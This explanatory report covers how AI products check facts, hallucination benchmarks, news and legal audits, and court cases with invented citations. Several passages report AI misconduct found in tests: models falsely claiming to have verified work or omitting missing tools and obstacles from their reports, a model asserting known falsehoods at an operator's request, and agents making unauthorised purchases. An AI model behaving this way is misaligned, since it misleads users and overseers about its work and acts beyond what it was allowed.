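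Some companies also sell optional checks to business customers. Amazon's Bedrock service, for example, can score how well a supplied source supports an answer and block the answer if the score is too low. The table shows what each step would do with the false sentence "The capital of Australia is Sydney".

| Step | What it tests | Would it stop the sentence? |
|---|---|---|
| Written reasoning | Whatever the model decides to recheck | Sometimes |
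| Web search | Nothing by itself, but it supplies evidence | Only if the model uses the evidence |
| Calculator or code | A calculation or a program | No |
| Displayed citations | Nothing by themselves, but the reader can open them | Only if the reader does |
| Safety classifier | Whether the text is harmful | No |
| Review of commands | Whether an action is safe | No |
| Support check for businesses | Whether a given source supports the answer | Only if the source is right |

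A safety check can still affect accuracy by changing which model answers. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 has classifiers for topics such as cybersecurity, biology and chemistry. When they detect a risky request, the older Claude Opus 4.8 answers instead, according to Data Science Dojo, a training company. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that Opus replaced Fable on about 8% of the tasks in an index of ten tests by the evaluator Artificial Analysis, mostly on science questions. The classifiers had not found factual errors by Fable on those questions.

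Users usually can't tell how much checking the model itself has done. Data Science Dojo gives figures from a test in which models could keep notes from one task to the next. Claude Opus 4.7 verified between 7% and 33% of its answers, and Fable 5 verified 73% in its strongest runs. These figures are second-hand and come from a single test, so they may be very different in ordinary chats.

A model may also give a false account of what it has checked. OpenAI tested this with coding tasks chosen to elicit misleading reports, such as claiming to have verified something when the model hadn't. At the highest reasoning setting, GPT-5.6 Sol, the previous leading model, made such reports four times as often as GPT-6 Astra. In another test, where the task called for a web search but the search tool was unavailable, GPT-5.6 Sol failed to mention the missing tool ten times as often as Astra. Both tests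 left out the standard instructions that OpenAI's products use to discourage this behaviour, so the rates in those products are probably lower.

The improvement did not fully carry over to the next release. Mowshowitz (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, summarises OpenAI's finding that the two November models were more likely than GPT-6 Astra to leave known obstacles out of their reports. A user who reads "I checked the figures" therefore has some evidence, but not proof, that the model checked them.

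### Self-verification in Fanar 2.0

*Fanar 2.0* (Abbas, Ahmad and colleagues, 2026) describes an Arabic and English system from the Qatar Computing Research Institute that has several kinds of check. Its main model has 27 billion parameters and builds on Google's Gemma 3. To reduce hallucination, its developers trained it on "structured self-verification traces", written examples of a model checking itself. Altinisik and Fatehkia, who worked on the VeriFY method, also co-wrote *Fanar 2.0*, so the examples may resemble VeriFY's, in which a model tests its first answer with a second question and declines to answer if the two answers disagree.

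FanarGuard, a separate model with 4 billion parameters, checks the system's inputs and outputs. It learned from 468,000 prompts and responses that annotators had rated for harmlessness and cultural alignment. Abbas and colleagues write that FanarGuard validates all outputs, but it checks only for safety and cultural fit, so a polite answer with the wrong date for a battle would pass.

Fanar treats quotations from the Quran differently. The model puts markers around them, and software validates the marked text after the model has written it. This test can be strict because there is a standard text to compare against. It can catch a misquoted verse, but a correctly quoted verse may still not support the ruling that the answer draws from it. Fanar passes questions about inheritance shares and zakat, a religious levy on wealth, to specialised components that do the calculation.

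The main benchmark results don't show how much self-verification helps. Fanar 2.0 scored 78.9% on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge in English, compared with 71.3% for the stronger of the two first-generation models. But the earlier model had only 9 billion parameters, and the developers also changed the training data. To isolate the effect of the self-verification examples, they would have to train the same model without them.

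### Factual scores for recent models

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the launch post of September 2026, gives the model a score of 4.2% on an "internal hallucination benchmark", compared with 12.2% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The post also describes a "capability-hallucination evaluation", which counts misleading claims about the model's own abilities, such as claiming access to a user's calendar when it has none. It says Astra was three times less likely to make inaccurate claims of this kind in one evaluation. The ratio of 12.2 to 4.2 is 2.9, so the benchmark score probably comes from that evaluation, and may not reflect how often Astra gets other facts wrong.

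*OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra’s evaluation metrics* (Forlini, 2026) reports that OpenAI changed Astra's figure from 4.2% to 2% within hours of publication and later changed it back. The figure for GPT-5.6 Sol went from 12.2% to 9.4% and back. An OpenAI spokesperson told Forlini that most evaluations vary by a few percentage points depending on the exact set-up. A change of that size is small for a score of 80%, but it could halve an error rate of 4.2%.

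Stanford researchers Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy told Forlini that the system card didn't even give the number of test items. Without it, readers can't tell how much of a difference between results could be due to chance. A result of 4.2% has a margin of error of about 1.8 percentage points with 500 items and about 0.6 points with 5,000.

The system card also describes a test of factual errors, based on ChatGPT conversations in which users had flagged a mistake by an earlier model. OpenAI measured how often a new model made any error in these conversations and how often it repeated the flagged one. OpenAI reports that Astra made substantially fewer errors than GPT-5.6 Sol, especially at low reasoning settings, but that the absolute error rates are much higher than in ordinary use because these conversations are unusually likely to make models hallucinate.

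This way of choosing questions can also exaggerate progress. Suppose an old model and a new one each get 10% of all questions wrong, but their errors are unrelated. The new model will get only 10% of the questions the old one missed wrong, so it will look far better even though the two are equally accurate. This problem affects the comparison between Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol to the extent that Sol made the flagged mistakes. The test also leaves out errors that users never noticed. OpenAI used the test again in *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026), the October update for two smaller models.

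In some earlier tests, OpenAI tried to represent ordinary use. For GPT-5, released in 2025, OpenAI's *Factuality on ChatGPT Production Traffic (Browsing Enabled)* gives error rates for real ChatGPT prompts with web search on. Later reports give quite different rates for the same model. The news site AIgazine reported results for thousands of prompts that imitated ChatGPT conversations, with answers graded by an AI that could search the web. The blog post *GPT‑5.2* (2025) repeats an average "hallucination rate" that the news site Mashable took from OpenAI's documentation.

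| Measure | GPT-5 Thinking | GPT-5.2 Thinking |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong claims, real prompts with search (OpenAI) | 4.5% | not tested |
| Answers with a major error, real prompts with search (OpenAI) | 4.8% | not tested |
| Wrong claims, imitation prompts (AIgazine) | 1.1% | 0.8% |
| Answers with a major error, imitation prompts (AIgazine) | 7.3% | 5.8% |
| Average hallucination rate (*GPT‑5.2*) | 16.8% | 10.9% |

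These models are no longer current, but the table shows why a single hallucination rate means little. GPT-5 Thinking had an error rate of 1.1% in one row and 16.8% in another. Part of the difference comes from whether a test counts wrong claims or answers with at least one wrong claim. If answers contain seven or eight claims, each with an independent 0.8% chance of being wrong, about 6% of answers will contain an error. Web search probably explains another part, since *GPT‑5.2* reports that the 10.9% rate fell when the model could browse.

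The first row also implies more errors than the second might suggest. GPT-5 Thinking averaged 7.2 correct claims per answer. If 4.5% of all its claims were wrong, it made about one wrong claim for every three answers, and most of these errors must have been minor. It still improved on OpenAI's previous reasoning model, o3, which made a major error in 22.0% of its answers on the same test.

Some companies report only relative changes. According to Claimer's *Public evidence library*, OpenAI announced that GPT-5.5 Instant made 52.5% fewer hallucinated claims than GPT-5.3 Instant on high-stakes prompts about medicine, law and finance. This could mean a fall from 20% to 9.5% or from 2% to just under 1%. Patients or lawyers need the actual rate to decide how carefully to check an answer.

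#### Questions with short answers

Tests with known answers are easier to interpret, though they cover a narrow part of what people ask. *Honesty & Hallucinations*, a digest of Anthropic's documentation from April 2026, reports that Claude Mythos Preview answered 70.2% of SimpleQA Verified correctly. Gemini 2.5 Flash got about 28% on the same test in Gekhman and colleagues' experiment. On AA-Omniscience, another test of factual knowledge, Mythos Preview scored 70.8% and the small Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 6.5%.

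Mythos Preview also took a test in 12 languages, with questions based on Wikipedia articles that had existed in only one language. It gave a wrong answer to 12.1% of the questions and, instead of guessing, responded that it was unsure about 55.2%. If the remaining 32.7% were right, about 27% of the answers it attempted were wrong, more than twice the error rate across all questions.

A newer model can abstain less than its predecessor. Anthropic's documentation reports that Claude Mythos 5.1 declined to answer fewer factual questions than Mythos 5 when it had no sources to consult. It gave more right answers and more wrong ones, and its net score was slightly lower. A test that counted only right answers would have ranked it above Mythos 5, which is the reward for guessing that Kalai and colleagues describe.

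Mythos 5.1 was also more willing than other recent Claude models to assert something it knew to be false when a company building a product on it asked for this in the system prompt and the model considered the harm low. Checking what the model knows would not catch these falsehoods, because it already has the correct information.

With web search, the best models do well even on BrowseComp, a test made up of questions whose answers are designed to be hard to find. In September 2026, OpenAI reported scores of 91.5% for GPT-6 Astra, 90.8% for Claude Opus 5 and 90.4% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Each question has one short answer, so the test doesn't measure whether every sentence of a long report is true. OpenAI notes that its scores are the highest achieved at any reasoning setting, and that ChatGPT's output may differ slightly because its instructions and tools are different.

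### Audits of news and legal tools

An audit of a finished product tests the language model together with its search, instructions and filters. In 2025 the European Broadcasting Union and the BBC published an audit of how ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity answer questions about the news. Journalists from 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries rated more than 3,000 answers on qualities such as accuracy, sourcing and context. They found at least one significant problem in 45% of the answers.

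Significant problems with accuracy, including invented details and outdated information, affected 20% of the answers, so 45% is not the share of answers that were false. Problems with sources, such as a missing or misleading attribution, affected 31%. The two figures add up to 51%, which is 6 points more than 45%, so at least 6% of the answers had both problems. Gemini had a significant problem in 76% of its answers, mainly because of its sourcing.

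The audit's accuracy figure is about four times the share of GPT-5 Thinking's answers that contained a major error in OpenAI's test, but the two measure different things. In the audit, journalists judged answers about news, which changes quickly and is their own field, while ChatGPT prompts include many easier requests. The audit also covered four consumer products, while OpenAI's figure is for a single reasoning model. The audit's answers date from spring 2025, before GPT-5, so they can't show how often the products of late 2026 get the news wrong.

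In law, Varun Magesh and colleagues at Stanford put about 200 questions to research tools from LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters that retrieve legal documents before they answer. They found that such tools hallucinated 17% to 33% of the time, a result published in 2025 and cited in UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026). They counted an answer as a hallucination if it got the law wrong or cited a source that didn't support it. An answer could therefore cite a real case, with a working link, and still count as a hallucination because the court in that case had never decided the point in question.

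The researchers tested these tools in 2024, so the rates may no longer apply. Fan and colleagues later found, as described in the previous section, that about a third of the legal claims by GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5 failed a check even when the models had web search. But they tested general models on deliberately difficult questions and counted claims instead of answers. Their result suggests that retrieval had not solved the problem for such questions, but it can't show whether the specialised legal products have improved.

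### Invented citations in court

Sometimes neither the product nor the person using it catches an error. In *Mata v. Avianca*, a personal injury case in New York, lawyers used ChatGPT for research and filed a document citing at least six court decisions that did not exist. When the other side and the court questioned the decisions, the lawyers submitted what they said were copies, which ChatGPT had also written. In June 2023 the judge imposed a $5,000 penalty, partly because the lawyers had failed in their role as gatekeepers.

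*AI Hallucination Cases*, a database kept by the French lawyer Charlotin, records this and similar cases from courts around the world. It covers decisions in which a court found or implied that someone had relied on content invented by AI, and a few in which AI use was only alleged. Most involve false citations, but in one Brazilian case a lawyer filed a fable co-written with ChatGPT. Charlotin had identified 1,455 cases by 17 May 2026. Vaquill, a company that wrote about the database for risk managers, reported 2,184 in the 10 October version, including 1,492 from the United States.

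That is an increase of 729 in 146 days, or about five a day. Some of the additions may be older decisions that Charlotin had only just found. Lawyers may also be using AI more, and judges may have become better at spotting false citations. Any of these would raise the count, even if models were inventing fewer cases.

The 2,184 cases can't be turned into an error rate because nobody knows how many court documents people have written with AI. If there were 100,000, the cases would be about 2.2% of them, and if there were 10 million, about 0.02%. The recorded cases also leave out false citations that a lawyer removed before filing and those that no court noticed. Including either would raise the model's error rate, but only the unnoticed ones would raise the rate in filed documents.

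The cases do show that a false citation can pass every check before it reaches a court. The model produced it, no other part of the product stopped it, and the lawyer or litigant filed it. Only then did an opponent or a judge notice. AFP's *Courts cracking down on error-strewn AI-assisted legal briefs* (2026) quotes New York judge Linda Kevins, who warned that such filings waste the court's and the other side's time and money.

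A legal argument can be sound even when a citation supporting it is false. Charlotin told AFP that some lawyers still win because they were right on the merits. In a recent case, a judge fined a lawyer $1,000 over invented decisions and ordered the lawyer to take a three-hour course on using AI, but granted part of the lawyer's request.

### What readers check

Citations help only if readers use them. The Pew Research Center tracked the web browsing of 900 American adults in March 2025. When Google showed an AI summary above its search results, people clicked a link in the summary in only 1% of visits. Many of these searches were probably for simple facts that nobody needed to check, and people may read a chatbot's answer more carefully than a search summary. Still, developers who rely on readers to open a product's sources can't expect them to do so routinely.

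Experiments can measure how often readers catch errors, because the researchers know which answers are wrong. Sofia Eleni Spatharioti and colleagues at Microsoft Research (2023) had people compare cars using either ordinary web search or a tool based on a language model. On routine questions, the two groups were about equally accurate, and the language model group finished faster. When the model gave wrong information, its users often accepted it and did worse than the web search group. In a second experiment, colouring parts of the answer according to the model's confidence helped people notice the errors. This would help less with errors the model makes with high confidence.

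A product can also have the user check what the model is about to do. In OpenAI's tests of models working in email, web browsers and other office software, one set of instructions required the model to get the user's approval before sending certain messages or making certain purchases. With these instructions, the share of runs with an unauthorised transaction fell from 38.0% to 7.4% for GPT-5.6 Sol and from 6.8% to 4.3% for GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI had designed the tasks to provoke mistakes, so the rates in ordinary work should be lower. Asking for approval works well for purchases because users know what they meant to buy. It would help much less with a date in a report, because a user who needed the model to supply the date wouldn't know whether it was right.

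UNC Law Library describes a change to one American state's court rules that requires filers to verify that the legal authorities they cite "exist and are accurately cited". Charlotin has developed an automated reference checker that looks for citation errors. A quick search of a legal database can confirm that a decision exists, but somebody usually has to read the decision to find out whether it supports the argument.
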